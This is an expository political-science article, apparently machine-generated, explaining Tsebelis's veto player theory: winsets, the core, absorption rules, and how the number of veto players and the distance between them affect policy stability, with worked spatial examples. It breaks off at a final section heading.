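# Veto Player Theory and the Stability of the Status Quo

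## Veto players, the status quo and policy stability

Veto player theory is a political science theory about how easily a political system can change its policies. In Greece a new law needs a vote of parliament, while in the United States it needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override the president's veto. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, George Tsebelis (2000) uses this contrast to introduce the veto player, an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. His main claim is that policy is hard to change when there are many veto players, when they want very different things, and when the members of each collective veto player think alike.

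The status quo is the policy in force before a decision, and every proposal has to beat it. Parliaments often vote directly between the two. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, the book that gives the theory its fullest form, cites Herbert Doering's data on 541 bills in eighteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. For 73 per cent of them, the parliament held a final vote between the bill and the status quo. The term "status quo" is slightly imprecise, because a policy other than the old one may take effect when a proposal fails. In the article that founded the theory, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, grants that "default solution" would be more exact but keeps the familiar term.

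Policy stability is the impossibility of moving far from the status quo, whether the status quo is good or bad. The term describes what changes are possible, so a country with very little policy stability can still keep a law for fifty years if nobody with power wants a different one. Tsebelis, adapting a remark by the political scientist V. O. Key, argues that the potential for change does not guarantee change but is necessary for it. Policy stability also differs from government stability. Tsebelis expects policy stability to make governments less stable, since a cabinet that cannot change anything has a reason to resign. Italy is his example of a country with stable policies and unstable governments.

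### Kinds of veto player

A president is an individual veto player. A legislative chamber is a collective one because it must agree to a bill but decides by voting, so no single member can block a bill that a majority wants. The United Nations Security Council contains both kinds. Nicholas Miller (2017) points out in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* that each of the five permanent members can stop a resolution alone, which makes each an individual veto player. But a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, so at least four of the ten rotating members must also support it, and those ten together form a collective veto player. An individual veto player can therefore be a whole state, provided that it casts one vote.

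Tsebelis also distinguishes veto players by the source of their veto. Institutional veto players, such as the American president and the two chambers of Congress, hold their veto under a constitution. Partisan veto players are parties in a governing coalition, whose position depends on election results and coalition agreements.

Constitutions rarely give parties a veto, but a party can gain one in practice by joining a stable coalition. Tsebelis imagines a parliament of five parties with a fifth of the seats each, so that any three make a majority. If the parties form a new alliance for every bill, none of them is indispensable, because the others can replace a reluctant partner. The parliament as a whole is one collective veto player. If parties 1, 2 and 3 instead form a government that always votes together, each of them can block a bill by refusing it. There are now three veto players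 instead of one, although the seats and the constitution are the same. Changing the law is therefore harder in a parliament with a stable majority coalition than in one with shifting majorities. In a note to *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis quotes a Danish Liberal leader on his party's time in such a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like."

Under these rules, Britain usually has a single veto player, the governing party. So do countries where one party dominates and, more contentiously, countries with single-party minority governments. Coalition governments, presidential systems and federations have several. Tsebelis leaves courts, powerful ministers and army officers out of the basic scheme because they hold a veto in only some countries, whereas every democracy has parties and a legislature.

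### What the theory replaced

Before 1995, political scientists mostly compared institutions in pairs: presidential and parliamentary systems, two-party and multiparty systems, and single-chamber and two-chamber legislatures. Each pair had its own literature and list of advantages and drawbacks. Tsebelis objected to this approach for two reasons.

Countries combine several kinds of institutions. The United States has a president, two chambers and two parties with weak discipline, while Denmark has a parliamentary government, one chamber and many disciplined parties. No single pair of categories, such as presidential and parliamentary, is enough to determine which of the two can change its laws more easily. The European Union fits none of these categories, and scholars have called it *sui generis*.

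He also complained about the evidence. English-speaking authors often compared Britain with the United States, but the two differ in regime, chambers, party discipline, bureaucracy and courts all at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Studying only presidential systems does not help much either, because it more or less restricts the sample to Latin America, where the countries have a good deal in common besides a president. Such cases can settle little. Juan Linz, for example, blamed the collapse of democracy in Chile on the presidential system, while Donald Horowitz blamed the plurality rule for electing the president.

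Tsebelis proposed starting with the policies a political system produces and asking who had to consent to them. In this approach, the older categories matter only through the veto players they create. His book examines four countries. One of the older schemes in the comparison, Arend Lijphart's, separates majoritarian democracies, where a bare majority governs, from consensus democracies, which spread power more widely.

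| Country | Regime | Party system | Lijphart's type | Veto players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Parliamentary | Two-party | Majoritarian | One |
| Greece | Parliamentary | Multiparty | Consensus | One |
| United States | Presidential | Two-party | In between | Several |
| Italy | Parliamentary | Multiparty | Consensus | Several |

Italy and the United States differ in all of the middle three columns, yet Tsebelis expects both to have stable policies and active judges and bureaucrats. Greece and Italy match in all three, yet he expects them to behave differently. These predictions make the theory testable. It predicts stability more firmly than change, because many veto players with distant aims guarantee stability, while a single veto player only makes large changes possible.

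### Forerunners

Tsebelis acknowledges that most of his ideas are probably old, but claims credit for the synthesis. He traces the contrast between proposing and vetoing to Livy, who wrote that the Roman tribunes were wrecking their own power by vetoing while the other side held the executive. He also cites James Madison's argument in the *Federalist* that a second chamber protects better the more it differs from the first.

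The first modern predecessors of veto player theory were the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who wrote *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider a person who is choosing a voting rule for a group and must weigh two kinds of cost. External costs come from decisions others take that hurt her. They fall as more people are required to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, when nothing can pass without her consent. The costs of reaching a decision rise as more people are required to agree, slowly at first, because a member who asks too much is easy to replace, and then very steeply near unanimity, because every member's consent becomes essential and each can hold out for the whole gain. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it may differ for different kinds of decision.

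Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, used formal models of voting to show that in the American system two chambers and a presidential veto tend to make outcomes stable, and that Congress's power to override the veto works against this. The "core" in their title is the set of policies that cannot be changed once in force.

Ellen Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, used historical cases to ask why doctors had blocked national health insurance in some European countries and failed in others. The strength of the profession did not explain the results. Swedish doctors were the scarcest of her three groups, with 1,120 inhabitants to each doctor in 1959 against 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland, and almost all of them belonged to one association. Yet they lost most heavily, and by 1969 the government had put every hospital doctor on a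 salary. Swiss doctors won despite having the weakest market position. The outcomes differed because of where a bill could fail. The Swedish cabinet had a secure parliamentary majority, so its decisions stood. French cabinets of the Fourth Republic had no such majority, and doctors could lobby members of parliament. In Switzerland opponents could force a referendum. Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies".

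A veto point is a place in the process where a bill could fail, whereas a veto player is an actor with its own aims. A second chamber that wants exactly what the first wants is still a veto point, but it will not stop anything the first has passed.

Some readers have found little new in veto player theory. The political scientist Michael Munger, reviewing the 2002 book for the Independent Institute, complained that it follows Buchanan and Tullock without citing them, and that a veto is simply a property right of the kind economists have long studied. But he praised the use of one framework for very different institutions. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, calls it "plain common sense" that actors with a veto use it to protect their interests, and that change is difficult if many of them disagree. He credits the theory with making this insight precise enough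 to compare countries and derive predictions, but he thinks the difficulties start there too.

### Why stability matters, and to whom

Two groups of scholars already cared about how easily governments can change policy, and they wanted opposite things. Many political scientists worried about governments that cannot act. When circumstances change or an old policy fails, a government should be able to respond. Kent Weaver and Bert Rockman drew up a list of ten capabilities that every government needs, among them the ability to innovate and the ability to impose losses on powerful groups. (Their list also includes keeping policies stable for long enough to work, so the division between the two groups is not perfectly clean.)

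Many economists worried about governments that act too freely. Their argument goes back to "Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A firm deciding whether to build a factory cares about taxes over the factory's whole life. The government can promise to keep them low, but once the factory is built, the owner cannot take the investment back, and the government has a reason to break its promise. A firm that foresees this does not build. A government that is unable to change the tax can therefore end up better off than one that is merely unwilling for now. Working in this tradition, Witold Henisz found that investment and growth, measured over a long period, are higher where the political system cannot change economic rules.

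Tsebelis takes no side on whether policy stability is good, arguing that the answer depends on whether one likes the status quo. He calls this a tautology and is surprised at how often people ignore it. Those who dislike the status quo will want a system that can act quickly, as opponents of apartheid did in South Africa, where a small minority controlled the government. Where civil rights are already law, their supporters have reason to prefer a system that cannot easily repeal them. An outside shock can also reverse the judgement, as when a jump in oil prices upsets an economy that had been growing well under its existing policies.

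Tsebelis adds that institutions are hard to change and apply to every issue, so the rules that protect good laws also protect bad ones. He thinks Americans who admire their constitution, which makes large changes difficult, are inconsistent when they blame Congress and the president for how little happens. For the same reason, he makes no claim about the direction of policy. He expects many veto players to preserve high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland.

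Munger thinks this neutrality gives up too much. His example is the *liberum veto* of seventeenth-century Poland, which let a single nobleman end a session of parliament and void everything it had done. Most people now blame the rule for Poland's downfall, but Munger is less sure, because a state can fail in worse ways than through a weak government, and he regards the stability of government policy as "something to cherish".

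The two positions apply to different decisions. Tsebelis's tautology is hard to dispute when someone is judging a single policy already in force. Buchanan and Tullock had in mind someone choosing a constitution, who has to judge many future policies without knowing what most of them will be. It makes sense for that person to prefer stability in general if they believe that governments do more harm by acting than by failing to act. Veto player theory neither supports nor refutes that belief.

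### Policies as points on a line

Tsebelis measures the distance between veto players using spatial models, which scholars of voting had used for decades. The simplest model has one dimension. For example, every possible defence budget can be a point on a line, with small budgets to the left and large ones to the right. Each actor has an ideal point, the budget she would choose if she decided alone, and she prefers whichever of any two budgets is nearer to it. Adding a second issue, such as the social security budget, turns the line into a plane, and each further issue adds another dimension to this policy space. The model assumes that an actor dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Tsebelis admits that real legislators may not feel that way, but he keeps the assumption because dropping it would complicate the drawings without changing the logic.

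Suppose that the defence budget is 40 billion, that the president's ideal point is 30 and the legislature's is 50, and that both must agree to any change. The legislature would block any cut and the president would block any increase, so the budget stays at 40, although this is neither's first choice. Any other budget between 30 and 50 would be stuck in the same way. If the budget were 10, both would want more and could agree on a range of increases, which the theory calls the winset of the status quo. The actors, their powers and their ideal points are the same in both cases, so counting the veto players is not enough to distinguish them.

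## Finding the changes that every veto player accepts

The defence budget is 10 billion, and the president and the legislature each accept any budget closer to their ideal point than that. The president's ideal point is 30 billion, which is 20 billion above the present budget, so she accepts anything between 10 and 50 billion. The legislature's ideal point is 50 billion, which is 40 billion above the present budget, so it accepts anything between 10 and 90 billion. The winset of the status quo is the set of budgets that both accept, those between 10 and 50 billion.

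The president accepts a budget of 45 billion, though it is 50 percent more than she wants, because it is 15 billion from her ideal point and the status quo is 20 billion away. In this model, a veto player compares each proposal only with the status quo and accepts any improvement.

### Building the winset

The same method works for any number of issues. Call the status quo q and the ideal point of player i xᵢ. Player i accepts a policy y if

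|y − xᵢ| < |q − xᵢ|

where the bars stand for distance. The policies that meet this condition fill a ball Bᵢ, which has its centre at xᵢ and the status quo on its surface. On a line the ball is an interval, and on a plane it is a disc. With n veto players, the winset is the part that all the balls have in common:

W(q) = B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ

*Veto players in presidential regimes* (Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga 2009) extends this formula to cover a president who can legislate by decree. She needs nobody else's consent, so the winset includes every policy in her ball. Without this addition, the formula applies only where no actor can change policy alone.

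On a line, each player's interval runs from the status quo, q, through the player's ideal point, xᵢ, to 2xᵢ − q, which is equally far on the other side. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that one of two players' intervals lies inside the other if both ideal points are on the same side of the status quo, and that the intervals do not overlap if the ideal points are on opposite sides.

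So when all the players are on one side of the status quo, the winset is the interval that the nearest player accepts. Its length is twice that player's distance from the status quo, or 40 billion in the example. The legislature's position makes no difference here, and the winset would still run from 10 to 50 billion if the legislature wanted a budget of 500 billion. When there are players on both sides, the winset is empty. If the current budget is 40 billion, for example, the president accepts only budgets between 20 and 40 billion and the legislature only those between 40 and 60 billion. The winset is also empty if the status quo is exactly what one of the players wants.

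A second issue gives the players more room to agree. Suppose the status quo is (0,0), where the first number is the change in the defence budget and the second is the change in the social security budget, both in tens of billions. Player A's ideal point is (2,0), so it wants 20 billion more for defence and no change in social security. Player B's is (0,2), so it wants 20 billion more for social security and no change in defence. They would deadlock on either budget alone, because B would veto a rise in defence spending and A a rise in social security. But if both budgets rise by 10 billion, policy moves to (1,1). This is about 1.41 units from each ideal point, whereas the status quo is 2 units from each, so both players accept.

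Each player's disc has a radius of 2. The two circles cross at (0,0) and (2,2), and the winset is the lens between those points. The straight line from (0,0) to (2,2) cuts the lens in half. Each half is a quarter of a disc, with area π, minus a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 2, which has area 2. The lens therefore has an area of 2(π − 2), or about 2.28. A full disc has an area of about 12.57, so both players accept roughly 18 per cent of the policies in each player's disc.

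This agreement depends on voting on the two budgets as a package. Some presidents have an item veto, which lets them approve parts of a bill and reject others. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga argue that this makes it harder to trade gains on one issue for gains on another. If A had an item veto, it could accept the extra money for defence and strike out the extra money for social security. The result would be (1,0), which B likes less than the status quo. If B foresees this, it will not agree to the package, and the status quo will remain.

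The winset contains every change that could pass, but the players can adopt only one, and which one depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis prefers to work with the whole set because it requires little information. Predicting a single outcome requires further assumptions about how the players bargain, whereas the winset follows from the fact that rational players don't accept a change they consider worse than the status quo.

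### When no change is possible

The core is the set of policies whose winset is empty. If every veto player is an individual and judges policies by distance, the core is the smallest convex set that contains all the ideal points. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a line, the core is the interval between the two outermost ideal points, so in the defence example it runs from 30 to 50. On a plane, the core is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at the ideal points, including the edge. With two players it is a line segment, and with three it is usually a triangle.

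The core has this shape because of the half-space condition, which states that some change is possible exactly when there is a direction in which a small step brings every player closer to its ideal point. On a plane, this means that someone could draw a straight line through the status quo with all the ideal points strictly on one side. (A half-space is the equivalent of one side of a line in any number of dimensions.)

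The proof needs one formula. Let v be an arrow of length 1, and take a step of length t from the status quo in the direction of v. Player i's squared distance from the new policy is

|q + tv − xᵢ|² = |q − xᵢ|² − 2t v·(xᵢ − q) + t²

Here v·(xᵢ − q) measures how far player i's ideal point lies ahead of the status quo in the direction of v, and it is negative if the ideal point lies behind. Suppose first that every ideal point lies ahead. Player i then gains from any step shorter than 2v·(xᵢ − q), because the middle term outweighs t². A step shorter than the smallest of these limits benefits everyone, so the winset is not empty.

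For the converse, suppose every player accepts some policy y. Let v be the unit vector pointing from q to y, and let t be the distance between them. Every player is closer to y than to q, so 2t v·(xᵢ − q) > t² > 0 for each i. Every ideal point therefore lies ahead of q in the direction v, which completes the proof.

This condition holds exactly when the status quo is outside the rubber band. If the status quo is inside the band or on it, it is a weighted average of the ideal points. For any direction v, the same weighted average of the numbers v·(xᵢ − q) is zero, so they cannot all be positive, and any move makes at least one player worse off. If the status quo is outside the band, let p be the nearest point of the core. Every point of the core is at least as far as p in the direction from the status quo to p, because otherwise the core would contain a point nearer to the status quo. The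 core includes all the ideal points, so the condition holds, and every player prefers p to the status quo. In the example with A and B, p is (1,1).

Miller shows that if a policy is in the winset, so is every policy on the straight line between it and the status quo. Anyone who accepts a large reform would thus also accept half of it over no reform, and a large reform cannot succeed where every small step toward it fails. This rule can fail when passing a law takes time and effort, because the players may find half a reform not worth the trouble.

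With more than two players, a deadlock can arise even when every pair could agree on a change. Add a player C to the example, with a veto and an ideal point of (−1,−1), so that it wants both budgets cut by 10 billion. A accepts only changes that raise defence spending, and B only changes that raise social security spending. C rejects every change that raises both, so no change can pass. Yet any two of the three could agree if the third had no veto. A and C, for instance, would both accept 2 billion more for defence and 4 billion less for social security.

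If C became more extreme and wanted cuts of 30 and 20 billion, policy would still not change. The deadlock would end if C were replaced by a player at (−3,1), who also wants a deep cut in defence but wants 10 billion more for social security. All three players would then accept an extra 2 billion for social security and half a billion for defence. Tsebelis draws a similar case, in which one player changes its mind with no effect on policy, but a successor with different preferences makes change possible. An election can therefore change a veto player's position greatly without making any new law possible.

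He adds that such results depend on the number of dimensions. Three ideal points form a flat triangle, so if a third issue comes up, a status quo slightly above or below the triangle is outside the core. The ideal points can surround a status quo on all sides only if there are more veto players than issues. Otherwise, some change is almost always possible, although it may be tiny.

Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset, the set of policies that can replace the status quo. If there are many such policies, one of them is more likely to meet any other requirements as well. If changing policy has drawbacks of its own, players will ignore slight improvements. He adds that when the winset is small, any change will also be small.

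The last claim does not always hold if size means area. Suppose two parties are 200 units apart on taxes, with the status quo halfway between them, and both want to spend one more unit on roads. The winset is a lens 2 units long and 0.01 wide. Its area is about 0.013, compared with 2.28 in the example with A and B, but the parties can still pass the full increase in road spending that both want. A more reliable limit is that no policy in the winset can be further from the status quo than twice the distance from the status quo to the nearest veto player's ideal point, because the winset lies inside that player's ball.

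### The assumptions about preferences

All these results depend on assumptions about what the players want, some of which matter much more than others. The assumption that players dislike too much and too little equally matters fairly little on a single issue. Miller's argument requires only single-peaked preferences, meaning that of two policies on the same side of her ideal point, a player prefers the nearer one. Dropping the assumption changes the lengths of the players' intervals, but for any two players, either one interval still lies inside the other or the two don't overlap. A president who particularly dislikes overspending might refuse any budget above 38 billion instead of 50, but she would still want more than 10.

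Judging policies by distance is more doubtful when there are several issues. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, cite a growing number of studies in which ordinary distance in a space of few dimensions fits preferences poorly, even in politics. Their theorems suggest that the small number of dimensions is a large part of the problem. They show, for a family of distance measures, that a space with as many dimensions as voters can represent any set of rankings. Two veto players' rankings of a list of policies can therefore always be represented on a plane, but its axes need not correspond to defence, social security or any other issue that a researcher could measure.

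Tsebelis also treats preferences as fixed. Ganghof agrees that some such assumption is necessary, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a player accepted a proposal because she lacked power or because she had changed her mind. But he objects that politicians usually favour policies as means to other goals, such as economic growth or winning elections, so their policy preferences also depend on their beliefs about what works. New information can therefore move several ideal points at once. If a war persuades both the president and the legislature that the country needs at least 60 billion for defence, the budget of 40 billion is no longer in the core, even though their basic aims and the constitution have not changed.

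Ganghof also doubts that players accept every small gain. An opposition party may lose votes by helping the government to get something done, especially if the result is far from what the party wants. He describes this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will tolerate in a new policy, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is one. Suppose that the opposition controls the legislature in the defence example, and that its ratio is 0.6. With a status quo of 10 billion and an ideal point of 50 billion, it tolerates a gap of 24 billion instead of 40 billion. It rejects any budget below 26 billion, so the winset shrinks from 10–50 billion to 26–50 billion. The rule about half measures then fails, because the legislature would accept a rise to 40 billion but veto a rise to 25 billion.

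The assumption of equal weights has larger consequences. In a coalition government that spends 100 billion each on defence and social security, party A might want to spend 110 billion on each and party B 90 billion. The status quo is halfway between their ideal points, so if both parties give the two issues equal weight, they cannot agree on any change.

Now suppose that A cares mainly about defence and B mainly about social security. Each party judges a policy by adding up its squared distances from what it wants, counting the squared distance on its main issue four times, and prefers a lower total. Someone proposes 105 billion for defence and 95 billion for social security. A's total falls from 4 × 10² + 10² = 500 to 4 × 5² + 15² = 325. B's total falls by the same amount, because it gains on social security what A gains on defence. Both parties therefore accept the change. They would have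 vetoed it if they had weighted the two issues equally, because each party's total would have risen from 200 to 250.

The trade works because the parties weight the issues differently. If both gave defence four times the weight of social security, stretching the defence axis would make the weights equal, and the status quo would still be halfway between the two ideal points, leaving no change that both would accept. Ganghof concludes that without equal weights and a ban on side payments, "virtually nothing general could be said" about the importance of veto players. Even many veto players could agree easily if each cared about a different issue.

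A side payment is something a player receives in return for accepting a change that it would otherwise veto. Suppose that the defence budget is 40 billion, and that each billion cut from it benefits the president by three units and harms the legislature by one. The legislature would normally veto any cut. But if the president offers it two units for every billion, perhaps in the form of support for another bill, both gain from a cut to 30 billion. Side payments can therefore let the players leave a status quo that would be in the core without them.

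Tsebelis excludes such deals from the theory. He accepts that they happen, but argues that including them would make almost every outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. This is a good reason for a modeller to leave them out, but not evidence that they are rare. The argument is also slightly overstated, because the president can buy the legislature's consent only if she gains more than the legislature loses, so payments do not make every change possible. But if payments are allowed, anyone predicting the outcome would have to compare the strength of the players' preferences as well as their positions.

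König and Junge (2011), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, ask why European Union member states with a veto usually support the European Commission's proposals even when their own positions are closer to the status quo. In the basic model, such a state would veto the proposal. Trades across issues could explain its support, since a government that gives way on one law may get what it wants on another.

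How far these deals weaken the theory depends on how easily the players can make and enforce them. A player has little reason to rely on a promise of future support if the other side may be out of office by then. An item veto can undo a package, as in the example with A and B, and a rule that limits each bill to one subject can prevent the players from assembling one. Tsebelis's model should work best where deals face obstacles like these.

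Tsebelis's claim that more realistic preferences would not change the logic is therefore partly right. If the players make no side deals, the winset is the set of policies they all prefer to the status quo, so giving another player a veto can never enlarge it, whatever the players want. But the claim that players with distant ideal points will struggle to agree depends on their caring about the same issues to a similar degree.

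## The number of veto players and the distance between them

Each new veto player adds one more condition for a policy to meet, so it may remove policies from the winset but can never add any. If Wₙ is the winset with n players and Bₙ₊₁ is the ball of policies that the new player accepts, the winset becomes

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∩ Bₙ₊₁

which is never larger than Wₙ. Tsebelis makes this the first proposition of his founding article. He claims only that the winset "does not increase", because some new players make no difference.

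In the example with two budgets, the status quo is (0,0), A's ideal point is (2,0) and B's is (0,2). Their winset is a lens with an area of 2.28. Suppose a third player, C, gains a veto and wants 20 billion more for each budget, so its ideal point is (2,2). C accepts every policy within about 2.83 of that point, which includes the whole lens, so the winset stays the same. C would like larger increases than A and B will agree to, but it has no reason to veto the ones they do agree to.

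Suppose instead that the third veto belongs to D, whose ideal point is (−1,0). D wants to cut defence spending by 10 billion and leave social security alone, so it accepts only policies that cut defence spending, while A accepts only policies that raise it. The winset is now empty, although D's ideal point is closer to the status quo than those of A, B and C. In this example, the veto of the player who wants the most change has no such effect.

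Other players would have a smaller effect. A player at (1,0), who wants half as much extra defence spending as A, would cut the area of the lens from 2.28 to about 0.96. A's veto would then be redundant, because A accepts every policy that this player accepts.

### The absorption rule

The existing veto players absorb a new one if its ideal point lies within their core, so its veto makes no difference wherever the status quo is. Tsebelis gives a short proof of this rule, which he credits to Macartan Humphreys.

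If the rule were false, there would be a policy y that all the existing players prefer to the status quo q but the new player does not, even though the new player's ideal point is in their core. On a plane, the line that crosses the midpoint of the segment from q to y at a right angle separates the points closer to y from those closer to q. The existing players all prefer y, so their ideal points are all on y's side. A rubber band around those points would stay on that side, so the whole core is there too. But the new player does not prefer y, so its ideal point is on the line or beyond it, and therefore outside the core, which contradicts the assumption. With more than two issues, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the dividing line.

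The converse is also true. If the new player's ideal point is outside the existing players' core, its veto matters for at least one status quo, its own ideal point. The new player would veto any change from that point, while the others could agree on one because the point is outside their core.

C is outside the core of A and B, which is the line segment from (2,0) to (0,2). Its veto makes no difference when the status quo is (0,0), but if the status quo were (2,2), C would block cuts that A and B both want. A broader rule covers players who are harmless for one particular status quo. Player i's condition for accepting a policy y, |y − xᵢ| < |q − xᵢ|, is equivalent to

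|y − q|² < 2(y − q)·(xᵢ − q)

Give each existing player a weight of zero or more, multiply its inequality by that weight, and add up the results. If the weights add up to w, and the weighted sum of the arrows xᵢ − q is the arrow c − q from the status quo to the new player's ideal point c, then

w|y − q|² < 2(y − q)·(c − q)

If w is at least one, the new player accepts y whenever the others do. Geometrically, a new player is harmless if the straight line from the status quo to its ideal point passes through or ends in the core. The line from (0,0) to C meets the core at (1,1), halfway along. In the earlier defence example, a legislature that wanted a budget of 500 billion was likewise harmless because the president's ideal point lay between its own and the status quo.

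Tsebelis's 1995 absorption rule was much narrower and applied only to players with identical positions, so a party between two others still counted as a separate veto player. The general rule changes the count for many coalitions. For instance, if a socialist party joins a government of social democrats and communists, and its position is between theirs on every issue in the same proportion, policy is no harder to change than before.

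### Counting the veto players in a country

Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. He first lists the institutions whose consent a law needs. If one of them has a stable majority, he replaces it with the parties that make up that majority. Finally, he removes any player that the others absorb. For example, a president may have a veto while three of the five parties in parliament form a stable majority coalition. The first step gives two veto players, the president and the parliament. The second gives four, the president and the three coalition parties. If the president's ideal point is within the core of the three parties, they absorb the president in the third step, and only the three parties remain.

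The first step includes only institutions that can stop a bill. Tsebelis leaves out the upper chambers of Britain and Austria, which can delay a bill but not defeat it, and the elected presidents of Ireland, Iceland and Austria, who have no veto in his classification. Scholars disagree more about the second step, deciding which parties in a coalition have an effective veto.

The third step matters most in France. A French government can pass some measures either as ordinances, which need the president's signature, or as ordinary laws, which the president cannot veto. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, Tsebelis treats him as absorbed, so the choice of procedure makes no political difference. But it did matter when a right-wing majority governed under the Socialist president François Mitterrand. He refused to sign the government's ordinances, so the majority had to introduce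 the same measures in parliament as bills, which removed him as a veto player. The strength of a veto therefore depends on whether the government can use another procedure.

Germany's veto players are harder to count. For much of the post-war period, the small Free Democratic Party governed with either the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats. The upper chamber, the Bundesrat, had to approve laws that concerned federalism, which by the 1990s were more than half of all laws. Tsebelis counted two veto players when the governing parties controlled the Bundesrat and three when the opposition did. But he also placed the Free Democrats between the two large parties. If he was right, his later rule absorbs them whenever both large parties have a veto, which leaves two veto players in either case. The opposition's control of the Bundesrat would then increase the distance between the veto players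 but not their number.

Whether a party's veto is redundant depends on the issue. Kathleen Bawn, whose work on German budgets Tsebelis cites, assumes that the Free Democrats want to reduce public spending. If they want to spend less than both large parties, the large parties' vetoes do not make theirs redundant on spending.

In the United States, party discipline is too weak for the second step, so the House, the Senate and the president usually count as three players. The distance between them changes with elections. After the Democrats won all three in 1992, Tsebelis counted them as a single veto player on at least some issues and reported that Bill Clinton's administration had ended the deadlock. By 2000 he described the three as close together but not identical, and used their differences to explain why Clinton's health care plan had failed while smaller changes later passed. The second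 description fits the events better, but Tsebelis wrote it after they had happened. To predict whether a president will be absorbed, a researcher has to know the president's aims as well as his party.

Governments can also change the number of veto players for a single issue. Tsebelis notes that the United States leaves interest rates to a central bank that decides by simple majority, because three separate veto players would be too slow. Sweden and Norway, where one party often governed alone, added veto players on wages by giving employers and workers a say in wage agreements. This made the agreements harder to change. A country's overall number of veto players can therefore be misleading when applied to a particular law.

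### When greater distance makes change harder

The second proposition in Tsebelis's article is that, with two players A and B, the winset cannot grow if A stays where it is and B moves directly away from A. This follows from the absorption rule. B's old ideal point is between A's and B's new one, so A and the new B absorb a player at the old position. The old B would therefore have accepted any policy that both A and the new B accept.

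The same argument works for any number of players and issues. If the old core lies within the new one, the new players absorb all the old ones, so for every status quo the new winset is the same as the old one or part of it.

The proposition does not cover every increase in distance. Suppose that the status quo is 0 on a line and the two veto players are at 1 and 2. They can agree only on policies up to 2, because the player at 1 rejects anything beyond that. If players at 3 and 10 replace them, the distance between the players grows from 1 to 7, but they can agree on policies up to 6. The new core is longer than the old one but does not contain it, and both players are further from the status quo. If only the player at 2 had moved, to 10, the new core would have contained the old one and the limit would have remained 2. Greater distance can enlarge the winset, shrink it or leave it unchanged.

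Tsebelis recognises that significant change is possible when the veto players are far apart but all on the same side of the status quo. This can happen when a policy is so outdated that they all want to move it in the same direction. When the position of the status quo is unknown, he recommends averaging over all its possible positions.

His claim about distance then holds up much better. If the status quo is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, players at 1 and 2 will be deadlocked 10 per cent of the time, and players at 3 and 10 will be deadlocked 70 per cent of the time. On a line, the distance between the outermost players determines how many policies are stuck, but it is a poor guide to how far the other policies can move.

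When there are several issues, the distances between players do not determine whether a player's veto matters. C, at (2,2), is 2 units from both A and B, and its veto makes no difference when the status quo is (0,0). A player at (0,0) would be just as far from each but would veto every change. A researcher who measures only the distances between players cannot tell these two cases apart.

France had two veto players before 1981 and two from 1981 to 1984. Tsebelis counts the first two as right-wing parties with similar positions. The second two, the Socialists and Communists, governed together but were much further apart and could not agree on policy changes. The Socialists had to drop the Communists before they could pass an austerity programme. This fits the claim that policy is harder to change when veto players are further apart, since their number was the same in both periods, but a single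 case cannot rule out other explanations.

### How much the number matters

On a single issue, the two outermost players absorb everyone between them, meaning that the players in between add no further constraint on policy change. Ganghof quotes Tsebelis as accepting that what matters in one dimension is the distance among coalition partners, which need not depend on how many there are. Five parties close together in the centre may find it easier to agree than two parties at opposite ends. The number still matters on average, because a larger group is more likely to include a player with an unusual position.

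An illustrative calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that n players have ideal points drawn independently and at random from a line of length 1, with every position equally likely. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the two at the ends. All the gaps have the same average length, 1/(n + 1). The core consists of the n − 1 gaps between the outermost players, so its expected length is

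(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If veto players' ideal points are drawn independently and uniformly from a line of length 1, the average length of the core is 0.33 for two players, 0.67 for five, 0.82 for ten and 0.96 for fifty. The first few players add most of this length. A third player adds 0.17 on average, while an eleventh adds only 0.015. The eleventh player is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order from left to right, and only the two end places are outside the core of the other ten. There is therefore a 9 in 11 chance that the eleventh player is absorbed, meaning that it leaves the core unchanged.

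If the status quo is also a random point on the line, the chance of deadlock equals the expected length of the core. With ten players, some change is possible only about 18 per cent of the time.

The number of veto players also limits the size of a change. Suppose that the status quo is at the left end of the line, so that every player wants to move to the right. Some change is then always possible, but the player nearest to the status quo limits its size. That player is 1/(n + 1) away on average and accepts a move of up to twice that distance, so the average limit is 2/(n + 1). This is 0.67 for two players, 0.18 for ten and 0.04 for fifty. A large group can therefore agree to leave a policy that everyone dislikes and still be unable to move far from it in one step.

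Political economists have used similar assumptions to compare countries. In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, Henisz (2000) derives a measure of political constraint from the number of branches of government with a veto and how preferences are distributed across and within them. According to the description of Henisz's *Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset*, the calculation treats the branches' preferences and the status quo as independent random draws from a uniform distribution along a line.

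Real veto players are rarely independent in this way. Parties tend to form coalitions with parties they agree with, and voters may elect a president and a legislative majority from the same party on the same day. Their ideal points will be closer together than random ones, so the calculation will overstate the effect of the number of veto players. It will understate the effect if voters choose an upper chamber to oppose the lower one. The formula is most useful as a baseline for judging whether a country's veto players are unusually close together or far apart for their number.

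### Why more issues make agreement easier

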